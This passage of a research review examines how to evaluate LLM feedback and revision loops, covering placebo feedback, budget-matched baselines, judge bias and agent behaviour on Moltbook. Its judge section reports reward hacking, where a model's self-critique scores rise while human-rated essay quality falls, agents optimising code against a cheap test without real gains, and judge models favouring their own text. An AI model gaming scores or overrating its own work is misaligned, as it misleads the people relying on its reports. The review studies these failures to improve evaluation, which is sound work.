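*Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) used a simpler placebo. Its system, iFlip, rewrites a text with as few changes as possible so that a classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories, assigns it a different category. For example, a film review might go from positive to negative. If the category stays the same, the writer receives feedback and tries again.

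One kind of feedback lists the words that most influenced the classifier. In the placebo arm, the list contained random words. The table shows how often OLMo2-7B, a small open model, changed the classifier's verdict. In the last two columns, the classifier judged how two sentences were logically related, and the writer could edit only one of them.

| Feedback | Film reviews | News topics | Logic, first sentence | Logic, second sentence |
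|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 74.2% | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| Random words | 97.0% | 79.4% | 67.2% | 76.4% |
| Influential words (SHAP method) | 96.8% | 80.2% | 58.7% | 76.0% |
| The classifier's confidence | 96.4% | 78.4% | 66.0% | 82.6% |
| The writer's own comments | 98.4% | 73.5% | 63.8% | 77.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that feedback generally helps and that random words help only modestly, but the placebo did better in their results than this suggests. Averaged over the four tasks, random words reached 80.0%, more than any of the six kinds of real feedback except the classifier's confidence, at 80.9%. Accurate lists still had some value, since pointing to the most influential words rather than the least influential raised success by about 1% and required 11% fewer edits.

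Random words may work by making the writer change something it would otherwise have left alone. All the arms, including the one without feedback, also stopped as soon as the classifier's output changed. Each arm therefore had a reliable signal of success, and variety was enough for repeated attempts to succeed.

A placebo can also do harm, which makes real feedback look better than it is. Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, showed this in training rather than in a live loop. They trained copies of a model to turn flawed mathematical answers into good ones. They gave the copies the same flawed answers but different critiques during training, and no critiques at test time.

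On AMC23, a set of competition problems, the copy trained with relevant critiques scored 31.7%. The copy trained with critiques of unrelated problems scored 18.3%, and the one trained with a fixed generic comment scored 26.7%. Relevant critiques therefore seem to add 13.4 points over the unrelated placebo and 5.0 over the generic one. In a writing loop, an unrelated comment could similarly lead the writer to fix a plot hole that doesn't exist. Testing a neutral comment of the same length would show how much of the difference comes from such damage.

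### Spending the same budget on more drafts

A loop that writes a draft, criticises it and revises it makes three model calls. The same budget could produce three drafts instead. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared these two uses of a budget on programming problems with known tests, which could identify a correct program from either method.

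When GPT-4 wrote ten programs and repaired each failure once, it solved 1.05 times as many problems as it did with 20 independent programs. When it wrote two programs and tried ten repairs of each, it solved 0.97 times as many as it did with 22 independent programs. Starting from ten different programs made it more likely that one was close to a solution, while repairs of a bad program often kept its faults.

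The quality of the explanation still mattered. When human programmers rather than GPT-4 explained the bugs, the share of repairs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. Olausson and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to repair was the model's limited ability to explain its own errors.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, removed the criticism one piece at a time. GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each of four kinds: making 24 from four numbers, colouring a graph so that connected points differ, planning how to stack blocks, and the same planning task with the names disguised. It had up to 15 rounds in each loop. The last two columns give results for GPT-4 answering the same prompt repeatedly, without seeing its earlier answers, until a checking program accepted one.

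| Task | One attempt | Self-critique | Checker reports "wrong" | Checker explains first error | Up to 15 fresh attempts | Up to 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Stacking blocks | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Disguised blocks | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

On three of the tasks, explaining the error helped hardly more than saying "wrong", and fresh attempts did about as well as either. Most of the gain came from making many guesses and reliably recognising a good one. When GPT-4 checked its own answers, it rejected 95.8% of correct graph colourings and then replaced them with worse ones.

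The content of feedback can be very valuable when the model can use it. In Stechly and colleagues' block-stacking tests, explaining the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, well above the score from 25 fresh attempts. This is a clear exception to the pattern they stress, in which the criticism mattered little.

Writers of stories and jokes have no such checking program, so extra drafts help them only if something can choose well among the results.

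Liang and colleagues found that extra search can also be mistaken for learning. One of their methods evolved a set of tests by mutating them. It seemed to catch 11 to 13 points more faulty programs than a single call, but at most about 2 points of this gain remained when they removed the tests on which acceptable programs disagreed. With the same number of candidates, independent calls did 6 to 19 points better than evolution.

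### One agent or several at the same cost

Debates between agents raise the same question, because every extra participant adds calls and every message adds text for the others to read. *PACE* gives a way to work out the cost. Suppose K agents talk for T rounds, and each reads the others' messages from the previous round. Let r be the share of a single call's text that is the answer rather than the prompt. The debate then costs as much as

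k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent answers. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, this comes to 10 + 10 = 20 answers. A comparison with one answer would give the debate 20 times the budget, and even a comparison with five would leave it well ahead.

*PACE* also sets a rule for unequal budgets. If a method without communication does at least as well as the debate on a smaller budget, communication was not worth the extra resources. To claim that communication helped, researchers need to compare the debate with a method that had at least as large a budget. Budgets can be measured in reasoning text, total text, money, time, independent attempts or uses of outside tools. No experiment can equalise all six, so researchers should choose which to match before they see the results.

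*PACE* applied this approach to nine published studies. Of the 123 multi-agent results that had beaten a single answer, 53 did not beat repeated sampling. On average, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower than sampled or budget-matched competitors.

One of those studies, a 2025 paper on debate by a different Choi and colleagues, compared one agent with five over 14 combinations of models and tests. One agent averaged 67.0%, a debate among five averaged 71.5%, and a vote among the five agents' answers before the debate averaged 74.7%. The debate's apparent gain of 4.5 points combines a gain of 7.6 points from having five answers with a loss of 3.1 points from discussing them.

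Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams the same budget of reasoning text on questions that require linking several facts. In their debate arm, two agents answered separately and criticised each other, and a third call combined the results. With 500 tokens (units of text slightly shorter than a word), a single agent averaged 39.0% over four models and two tests, and the debate averaged 38.0%. With 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning, the debate led by 37.0% to 29.0%. At every larger budget, the single agent had the best score or was statistically tied with the best.

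*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* also warns that equal allowances may not lead to equal amounts of reasoning. Gemini 2.5 showed less reasoning in one long call than in several short ones with the same total allowance. Asking the single agent to examine ambiguities before answering often improved its score.

*PACE* tested debate on a puzzle that splits the evidence among the agents, where we might expect discussion to do better because each agent knows something the others don't. The debate beat a method that used less compute and no discussion, but it did worse than a placebo with mismatched content and worse than random guessing among the four options. Agents that hold different facts still have to share and use them for discussion to help.

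These tests all have correct answers, and a program can count votes on them. For open-ended text, *PACE* recommends a different baseline, in which the model writes several independent drafts and one further call reads them all and picks or combines the best. This comparison would suit Li and colleagues' science-fiction writers.

### The same error under two labels

A model may treat a text differently depending on who seems to have written it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in the model's own unfinished answer or in the user's message. In one example, the model stopped without correcting the error when its own answer said that 1 + 1 is 3, but corrected it when the user made the same claim.

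Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

1 − P(correct answer | error in the model's text) / P(correct answer | error in the user's text)

For example, if a model recovered from 80% of errors in the user's text but only 28% of the same errors in its own, its blind spot would be 65%. The average blind spot was 64.5% for 14 open models without extended reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

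Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. The word contains no information about the mistake, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these errors. Tsui attributes the problem to training examples, which rarely show a writer correcting a mistake. Training one model on 5,306 examples of correction reduced its blind spot by 76.0%.

The effect on real mistakes is much smaller. Models caught only 4.3–10.8% of the errors they had made naturally and left uncorrected when those errors were presented as coming from outside. Planted errors are often ones the model would never have made, but its natural errors may reflect missing knowledge.

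The experiment also changes more than the label, because the model continues an answer it has already begun in one arm and starts a new reply in the other. Self-Refine starts a new step for its criticism, so it may avoid part of this problem even though the same model does the criticising. To isolate the label, a study could show the same draft in a new message each time, described once as the model's own work and once as another model's. It could test feedback the same way, describing identical comments as private notes in one arm and as an audience's reactions in the other.

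### Arms that would separate the explanations

A study comparing private and public feedback would need to vary one feature at a time, which is hard because public discussion tends to change several at once.

If source, grounding, publicity and persistence each have two settings, testing every combination takes 16 arms. Starting from private self-critique and changing one feature at a time takes five, but it could miss effects that depend on a combination. For example, public discussion might help only if the writer can still read it when starting the next piece.

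Detecting small effects also requires many tasks. With 138 tasks, Liang and colleagues could measure the value of accurate details for Qwen2.5 only to within about 1.9 points. Halving that uncertainty would take roughly four times as many tasks, or about 550. Stories and jokes would probably require even more because readers' tastes differ.

| Question | One arm | Other arm | What stays the same |
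|---|---|---|---|
| **Source:** does another critic help? | The writer's model criticises the draft | A different model criticises it | Information, length and label |
| **Grounding:** do real reactions help? | The critic sees readers' reactions to this draft | The critic sees readers' reactions to another draft | Critic, number of reactions and length |
| **Publicity:** does open discussion help? | Critics comment without seeing one another's posts | The same critics read and answer one another | Number and length of comments that reach the writer |
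| **Persistence:** does keeping feedback help? | Comments stay in memory for later pieces | Neutral text replaces the comments after each piece | Earlier drafts and length of context |
| **Label:** does the apparent author matter? | Comments appear as the writer's own notes | The same comments appear as an audience's | Every word of the comments |
| **Content:** does the advice itself help? | Comments on this draft | Comments on another draft, and neutral comments in a third arm | Number, length and tone |
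| **Another attempt:** does feedback beat plain revision? | Revision with comments | A bare request to improve the draft | First draft and number of revisions |
| **Budget:** does the loop beat more drafts? | The full feedback loop | Independent drafts, with one call to choose among them | Total text or cost |

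## How the choice of judge changes the result

Even a study with every control arm needs a judge that can recognise a better text. A judge that shares the critic's habits may give revisions higher scores when readers see no improvement, and one that attends mainly to polish can miss a repair that readers would value.

### Rising scores and declining essays

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of this problem. Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Researchers had mostly studied it in training, but here it appeared in a loop that did not change the model's weights.

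The experiment began with 23 personal essays people had written for college applications. One model acted as both writer and critic, with different instructions for each role but the same scoring guide. In each of five rounds, the critic scored the essay from 1 to 10 on grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score, and suggested changes. The writer then revised the essay.

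Pan and colleagues compared the critic's scores with those of two other judges. One was a copy of the same model that was given one essay at a time, without the earlier drafts and comments. The other was a group of 23 people with a background in the humanities. Three of them scored each essay, and nobody read two versions of the same essay.

With GPT-3.5, the critic's scores rose and then levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. The scores from the copy of GPT-3.5 outside the loop stayed close to the human scores. GPT-3.5 could therefore score the essays much as people did on average, as long as it didn't have their revision history.

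A published run shows how the scores rose. The essay in that run is a student's account of leading a speaking team whose members skipped practice. The critic gave the essay 5 for detail and asked for vivid sensory descriptions. The writer mostly swapped words, for example changing mud that clung to the student's trousers to mud that splashed onto them. The critic praised the vivid descriptions and raised the score to 8. When the critic asked for more reflection, the writer added two sentences about trust and motivation after the student's closing joke, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. In the next round the writer returned the essay unchanged, and the critic lowered its score for detail from 9 to 7.

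Pan and colleagues also varied whether the writer and critic each saw one or three earlier rounds. The critic's scores diverged from the human scores when writer and critic saw the same number of rounds, and diverged further with three than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap between the critic's and human scores was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that the same model with the same context is susceptible to the same shortcuts in both roles. But each setting had only 23 essays, so the experiment could have missed a smaller gap.

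The critic and the human readers both saw continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also inflated the scores of its own essays, but by less, and the human scores rose in the later rounds. This suggests that stronger models have less of a problem, although comparing two models provides only weak evidence.

### What later models do

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the essay experiment with current models. The closest recent study is *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026). Seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, produced data-analysis projects with code and a short paper. A grader model scored each project on 26 criteria and commented on it, and the writer revised it twice. Every model graded projects from all seven models, including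 its own.

The average score from the graders inside the loop rose from 59% to 76%. Alexander then had all seven models mark the first and final versions. Excluding the marks writers gave their own work, the average rose from 58% to 73%. Most of these marks came from models that had played no part in the run, so little of the gain seems to come from critics favoring revisions that followed their own advice. Revision without feedback raised the average to 65%, about half of the improvement.

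This result is more reassuring than the essay result, but it doesn't test the same thing. Alexander's graders saw each version without the earlier ones, and even GPT-3.5 had agreed with people under that condition. Also, no person graded the models' projects.

The size of the gain still depended on the judge. It was 13 points with Gemini 3.8 Flash, 22 with GPT-6 Luna and 32 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini gave full marks to 51% of the submissions it graded, and a revision can't score higher than a first draft that already has full marks.

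When a system optimises hard for a score, the score can still rise while real quality stays flat or falls. *SpecBench* (2026) includes a study of agents that repeatedly optimised code against a test that takes little compute. On two benchmarks, 73.8% and 46.8% of the optimisations improved the test result without improving performance on the real task. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers trained a model on creative writing, using another model's scores as the reward. The reward kept rising after results on a separate writing benchmark had begun to fall.

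### How self-bias grows

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how far a model overrates its own work. They defined self-bias as the average difference between the model's score for its text, θ̂ᵢ, and the text's true quality, θᵢ:

bias = (1/n) Σᵢ (θ̂ᵢ − θᵢ)

A bias of zero can hide lopsided errors, such as many small underestimates and a few large overestimates. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured distance skewness. If xᵢ is the error on text i, and the sums run over all pairs of texts,

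skewness = 1 − Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / Σ|xᵢ + xⱼ|

This is 0 when the errors are symmetrical around zero and 1 when every text gets the same overestimate.

Six models refined translations, texts that had to include given words, and solutions to mathematics problems. Translations were scored from −25 to 0 (perfect). A graduate student scored samples of three models' Yoruba-to-English translations before refinement and after ten rounds. Measured against these scores, GPT-4's bias grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The translations did not measurably improve, though automatic measures of fluency and clarity went up.

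One sentence to be translated was about mice that used to have diabetes but no longer did. GPT-4 wrote that four rats without diabetes had developed it. Over two revisions it changed little more than the phrasing, yet the score it gave itself rose from −11 to 0 while the human score stayed at −11. GPT-4 fixed the meaning when the feedback came from a program that could compare its draft with a correct translation. The program marked the errors but didn't supply the right wording.

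Some of this growth may come from how the loop selected revisions, rather than from a model liking its own style. The loop kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version, which favours texts the model happens to overrate. If several drafts are equally good and their scores contain random errors with standard deviation σ, the top-scoring draft out of four will be overrated by about 1.0σ on average, and the top one out of 32 by about 2.1σ. Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when models chose the best of their own translations. The smallest Llama 2 model had a bias of 8.8 with one draft and 20.9 when it chose from 32. A fresh score from a judge with independent errors would remove this part of the bias.

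### Do models prefer their own text?

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text from others. It is hard to distinguish from a real difference in quality, since a strong model's text may be better.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether models favour their own writing by having them judge one another's news summaries. If GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with an average confidence of 60%, then GPT-3.5, applying the same standard, should prefer its own with an average confidence of 40%. For every pair of models, the two figures added up to more than 100%, so at least one model in each pair was favouring itself.

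GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Training models to recognise their own text better strengthened their preference for it. On one of two sets of articles, swapping the labels made GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switch to the summary labelled as their own.

Hiding the labels doesn't stop judges from favoring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced this preference by about 8%.

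Other recent results are mixed. Stahl and colleagues checked the judges of their story feedback and found that Gemma and Llama favoured their own model families by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, compared with the other judges, while Qwen judged its own family 2.8 points more harshly. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference after subtracting human scores for the same answers.

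Differences in judges' overall strictness also make self-preference harder to measure. In Alexander's study, Haiku 4.5 scored its own final projects 37 points above the other graders' average, while Opus 5.5 scored its own 7 points below. But Haiku graded nearly every agent's work leniently and Opus graded nearly every agent's work strictly, so the first gap overstates Haiku's self-preference and the second may hide some in Opus.

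### Agreement with readers of creative writing

In *Beyond Correctness*, the specially trained judge that far outperformed general-purpose models in English scored lower in Chinese, at 73.3%. Another judge of the same type and size reached only 56.8% in English and 50.3% in Chinese, so reasoning before scoring doesn't guarantee accurate judgments of quality.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested newer judges on a sample of the same pairs. They showed each pair in both orders, with and without written criteria. The figures are the percentages of verdicts that matched the human experts' verdicts.

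| Judge | Without criteria | With criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with extended reasoning | 63.9 | 63.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1 | 50.8 |

The benchmark left out the closest calls, keeping a pair only if at least two of three trained annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. The strongest models in Alexander's study are newer and may do better.

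In other collections, the results depend on which preferences the judges are compared with. *LitBench* (2025) found that the best general-purpose judges predicted readers' votes on Reddit almost as well as specially trained ones. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) combined five sets of writing preferences and found that leading models predicted them at close to chance. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), a model's scores for novelty predicted the preferences of both experts and the public, but its scores for how well expressions suited their context predicted only the public's.

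A weak judge tends to hide gains. Let p be the share of pairs in which readers prefer the revised text, and q the chance that the judge agrees with them on any pair. The judge will then prefer the revised text in a share

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

of pairs. If readers prefer it 75% of the time and the judge is right 60% of the time, the measured win rate is only 55%. With 250 pairs, the number in the comedy experiment, that would be hard to tell from chance.

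A model judge can also rate stories so highly that a revision has no room to score higher. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected ratings of 100 stories written by people and 100 written by models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human raters gave the two groups similar scores for creativity, 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. An open-weight model judge gave the human stories 4.90 and every model-written story a 5.

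On the human stories, the judge's rankings matched people's best for elaboration, with a rank correlation of 0.31, and barely matched them for surprise, at 0.01. The judge's creativity scores were also most closely related to its elaboration scores, whereas people associated creativity more with novelty, originality and surprise. Tutone and colleagues used only one judge, but the result suggests that a loop could raise a story's score by adding detail without making the story more inventive.

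### Why the bias can run either way

Suppose a critic says that a story needs more sensory detail, and the writer adds some. A judge that uses the critic's model or scoring guide will probably count this as an improvement whether or not readers wanted it, and so overstate the value of the feedback.

*Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026) shows that a gain of this kind can be hard to interpret when the same model judge writes the critic's reports and gives the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted patents and revised them over four rounds. At its fastest setting, the average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 out of 10 with the critic's reports and to 6.33 with plain revision.

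A patent attorney then scored 22 drafts separately. The attorney's overall scores correlated well with the judge's (0.72) but were 1.85 points lower on average. The correlation varied widely by criterion, from 0.83 for figures to 0.10 for the strength of the legal claims and 0.04 for how well the patent would withstand examination. The judge's feedback may have improved the drafts, but its lead of 0.38 points over plain revision doesn't show that an attorney would see the same advantage.

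A judge that generally prefers polished text makes the opposite mistake. It may rank a smooth revision that leaves a plot hole above a rougher one that fixes it, and so underrate the feedback that pointed it out. The judge in the user-feedback study similarly passed over answers that had fixed the user's problem.

Alexander tested this by planting seven faults, one at a time, in a project that averaged 95%. A wrong headline result lowered the average to 92%, and leaving out an adjustment that the paper still described lowered it to 90%. Only fabricated data, which scored zero under the rules, had a large effect. Feedback that led a writer to correct the headline result would therefore have raised the score by about three points, less than the typical spread when one grader scored the same project three times.

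A judge's preference for model-like prose can reverse a ranking. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but a model judge gave them an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness and gave GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490. If a human comment made a draft sound less like a model's writing, this judge might score the revised draft lower.

### People are not neutral judges either

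Replacing a model judge with people doesn't always bring the scores closer to expert opinion. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), crowd workers agreed with experts much less than two model judges did on the coherence, consistency and relevance of summaries. On fluency, both the crowd workers and the models disagreed with the experts.

Readers can also agree on the direction of a difference but not on its size. For *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three people scored Korean essays by students and by four models. All three rated every model above the students on average, but the gap ranged from 9 to 31 points, depending on the reader and the model. If the study had used only one of these readers, the size of the advantage it reported could have depended on which one.

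Experts have trained tastes and, as Chakrabarty and Dhillon point out, aren't always representative of the people who buy books. The choice of judge should depend on who the text is for. For example, an editor's opinion matters for a literary magazine, while subscribers' opinions matter for a local newsletter.

The setting in which judges encounter the work also affects the result. Readers in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared excerpts side by side, whereas a novel's usual reader reaches the same passage after many chapters. Raters of stand-up comedy often read the material silently instead of hearing it performed for an audience. Judging work outside its usual setting could put public feedback at a disadvantage. If regular readers persuade a columnist to drop an overused joke or bring back a familiar character, a stranger who reads only one column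 may see no improvement or miss the reference.

### What a sound evaluation needs

The judge should be independent of the critic. At a minimum, it should run on a different model, without access to the critic's comments or the earlier drafts. Models from different developers can share errors, so people should also score a sample. In *iRULER* (2026), a study of essay revision, two expert English tutors checked a model judge by scoring 96 of the 192 essays.

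Judges should not be told which text was written later, and each text should be shown first equally often. In Panickssery and colleagues' study, GPT-4 reversed 25% of its preferences when the two summaries swapped places, GPT-3.5 reversed 58% and Llama 2 reversed 89%. Labels such as "draft 3" can also create an expectation of progress. *MaRGen* (2025), which describes a system that writes market reports, tested for this by having a model compare versions without being told which round each came from. The model still preferred the later versions, so expectation alone didn't explain the rising scores.

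Several people should read each text, and a model judge should score it more than once. When Alexander's graders marked the same final project three times, their scores differed by almost 4 points on average. About half of the changes in score between rounds were smaller than the grader's own variation. Repeated scoring reduces this noise but not a judge's consistent bias, so a study also needs judges with different tastes.

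Researchers should choose which qualities to measure before they see the results, and report each one separately. An overall score would have hidden that an essay lost depth while its grammar improved, and that a monologue became more aggressive as it became funnier. The patent study shows that researchers also need to check the judge on each quality, because good agreement about figures is little evidence that it understands legal claims.

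Finally, a study should report the length of the texts. In Alexander's experiment, the median paper grew from about 3,600 words to 4,300 over two revisions, and both people and models may take length for effort or depth. With enough pairs, researchers can estimate the effect of length with a simple model:

log(P / (1 − P)) = α + β·log(L₂ / L₁)

Here P is the probability that a judge prefers the revised text, and L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the first and revised versions. When the lengths are equal, the last term is zero, so α indicates whether the judge would still prefer the revision. This adjustment can remove too much if the extra words are the improvement, such as a missing scene a reader asked for. Asking writers to keep to a fixed length avoids some of this problem but rules out revisions that need more space.

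## Agents that receive public feedback on live platforms

On a live platform, readers choose what to read and whether to respond, whereas judges in an experiment read a text because researchers ask them to. The writer may also never see the readers' response. Researchers have studied this kind of feedback on Moltbook, where agents react to one another's posts, and on X's Community Notes, where people rate fact-checking notes that AI systems write.

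### How an agent takes part in Moltbook

Moltbook works much like Reddit. Posts belong to topic communities, and each agent has a running score called karma. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes most of the agents as personal assistants, coding agents and other tools that use the site in addition to their main tasks.

Most of these agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program for agents. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Form Without Function* that a timer called the heartbeat regularly wakes the agent, which then downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it. The agent looks at the feed, may comment or post, and then stops until the next heartbeat. Moltbook's instructions first set this check for every few hours, then for every 30 minutes from 5 February 2026.

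### Do agents write more like their popular posts?

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li and colleagues tested whether agents move towards their better-received posts. They put each agent's posts in order and split them into windows of ten. In each window, they picked the three posts with the highest scores (upvotes minus downvotes) and the three with the lowest. They then averaged the embeddings of the high group, the low group, the whole window and the next window. Their measure, Net Progress, is

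NP = [d(next, low) − d(now, low)] − [d(next, high) − d(now, high)]

where d is 1 minus the cosine similarity. A positive value means that the agent moved towards its popular posts relative to its unpopular ones.

Suppose an agent's three most popular posts are about beekeeping and its three least popular are about token prices. The average of its current ten posts is at a distance of 0.20 from each group. If the agent then writes more about bees, the average of its next ten posts might be 0.12 from the beekeeping posts and 0.27 from the token posts. Net Progress is the change in distance from the token posts minus the change in distance from the beekeeping posts, or 0.07 − (−0.08) = 0.15.

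Agents change subject for many reasons, so Net Progress will be positive in some windows by chance. Li and colleagues therefore calculated a permutation baseline by shuffling the ten scores among the ten posts and calculating Net Progress again. After shuffling, a token post might count as a success. This breaks the link between posts and votes without changing what the agent wrote. If agents learn from votes, Net Progress should be higher with the real scores than with the shuffled ones.

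They did not, since the real values centred on zero and almost completely overlapped with the shuffled ones, both for meaning and for patterns of wording. Li and colleagues also compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards, and found that commenting did not make the agent's writing more like that post.

Net Progress would miss some kinds of learning. An agent that kept writing about bees but wrote better endings could score zero. A few agents could also have adapted even if the average was zero. The measure uses only votes, so it doesn't test whether agents learned from written criticism.

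### More posts and weaker personas

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They followed 148,335 agents through Moltbook's first month and report that agents respond strongly to social rewards, based on what each agent did after its most upvoted post.

Feng and colleagues first calculated the share of an agent's posts that came after this high point. They treat a share above 50% as a sign that the reward led to more posting. The share averaged about 60% among the agents with the most karma and about 35% among those with karma of around 5.

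But 50% is not what chance would produce. If an agent has written n posts and each is equally likely to be the most popular, the expected share after it is

(n − 1) / (2n)

because the top post counts towards the total but not towards the later posts. This comes to 33% for three posts and 37.5% for four, and approaches 50% only when there are many. Agents with very little karma tend to have posted little, so a share of 35% is roughly what we would expect if votes had no effect.

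The 60% figure is above chance, but it may reflect timing. An agent that posts once a day for 20 days and has its top post on day 5 makes 75% of its posts after that one without changing its pace. Early top posts may have been common because attention was easier to get then. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the share of posts with any comments fell from 90.1% to 32.0% after the change on 5 February, when the number of posts rose sharply. Comparing posts per day before and after the top post would have avoided this problem.

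Feng and colleagues also compared posts with each agent's description of itself. Among 9,214 agents, 71.0% wrote posts that resembled their description less after the top post than before it. The average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256.

This drop has another possible cause. In February, agents flooded Moltbook with posts containing short blocks of code that created units of a digital token. These posts made up 57.2% of the dataset and 96.0% of posts on 9 February. They resemble almost no agent's description, so an agent that started creating tokens after its top post would seem to drift from its persona even if votes had no effect. An analysis that ignored votes also found that agents' posts became less similar to their descriptions over their first seven days.

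A check like Li and colleagues' shuffling would help here too. Researchers could pick a random post from each agent, repeat both calculations around it and see how much of each change remained.

### Volume, persona and direction

The two sets of findings can both be true because they rest on different measures. An agent can post more, or stray from its self-description, without learning what readers liked. Suppose the agent in the example describes itself as a beekeeper, does very well with a post about bees and then posts twice as often, mostly about token prices. Its volume rises and its similarity to its persona falls, but its Net Progress is negative.

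Li and colleagues conclude that agents ignore feedback, which conflicts with the interpretation in *MoltNet*. Their test is better controlled, since *MoltNet* reports larger changes but has no chance baseline. Neither study shows that agents improved their writing by learning from an audience. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) suggests that upvotes reward agreeable posts and that agents increasingly seek approval. The Net Progress results do not support the claim that agents increasingly seek approval.

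### Whether the feedback reached the writer

Researchers can see votes and comments, but not an agent's context. In the comedy club, the memory ensured that performers received some of the discussion, whereas Moltbook doesn't guarantee that agents receive any.

Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 41 archived versions of the site's instruction files and found that the checklist did not tell agents to look for replies to their own posts until about 1 March. Feng and colleagues' data ends on 28 February, and Li and colleagues' paper is dated 19 February, so much of the feedback in both studies may never have entered the writer's context. In 91.4% of threads with comments, the original poster never joined in.

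The new checklist put replying to activity on an agent's own posts first. Over the next four days, post authors took part in 12.7% of threads, compared with 13.1% before, though four days may be too short to see an effect. Another new instruction was not to post just because time had passed, and the number of posts per day fell by 48%.

In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) inspected OpenClaw's code and found that an agent's output depends mainly on what the program places in its context, including identity files, instructions, stored notes and material from the site. They argue that apparent social learning may be a short-lived reaction to that context. An agent could pick up an idea from a comment thread and lose it by the next session.

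How much an agent retains also depends on its owner. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes agents that researchers deployed on Moltbook with different sets of instructions. One set forbids the agent to read earlier session logs or write to its memory files, while another keeps the usual memory instructions. Models often fail to act on feedback even when it is correct, so an outside observer can't tell whether an agent that doesn't act on a comment never saw it, forgot it, or remembered it but failed to use it.

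### Few votes and generic comments

Even an agent that read and stored all its feedback might have learned little from it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 53.9% of posts and 97.3% of comments had no upvotes. The top 1% of agents received 43.5% of all upvotes on posts. Upvotes outnumbered downvotes by about 163 to 1, so agents rarely learned that readers disliked a post. The checklist also did not include upvoting until March.

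The comments were often no more informative. A classifier found that 64.6% of comments had no argumentative connection to the post. Dube and colleagues judged 47.9% of comments to be mainly pleasantries, promotion or stock responses.

The shortage of votes also weakens the Net Progress test. If only two of an agent's ten posts have any votes, the third "high" post and all three "low" posts must come from eight tied posts. The real ranking is then almost as arbitrary as a shuffled one, so the two would give similar results even if the agent learned from votes. The test also needs at least 20 posts per agent, but the average agent in *MoltNet* wrote seven.

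Comparing scores before and after feedback would run into a different problem, regression to the mean. An agent's most popular post usually scored high partly by luck, so its next post will tend to score lower even if the agent changes nothing. After an unusually unpopular post, the next will tend to score higher. A researcher could wrongly conclude that praise makes agents worse and criticism makes them better.

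### The owner as part of the loop

Some changes in an agent's writing come from people. Early on, a security flaw in Moltbook let people post as any agent. Security researchers also traced the 1.5 million agents the platform then claimed to about 17,000 human accounts. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used post timing to estimate how common human influence was. An agent on a timer should post at fairly regular intervals, while prompts from a person should make the intervals uneven. By this measure, 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to analyze looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced.

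However, uneven timing doesn't prove that a human is involved. Among the 100 most active agents still posting near the end of the dataset, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 posted irregularly, typically with less than four minutes between actions. They attribute this pattern to automated bursts.

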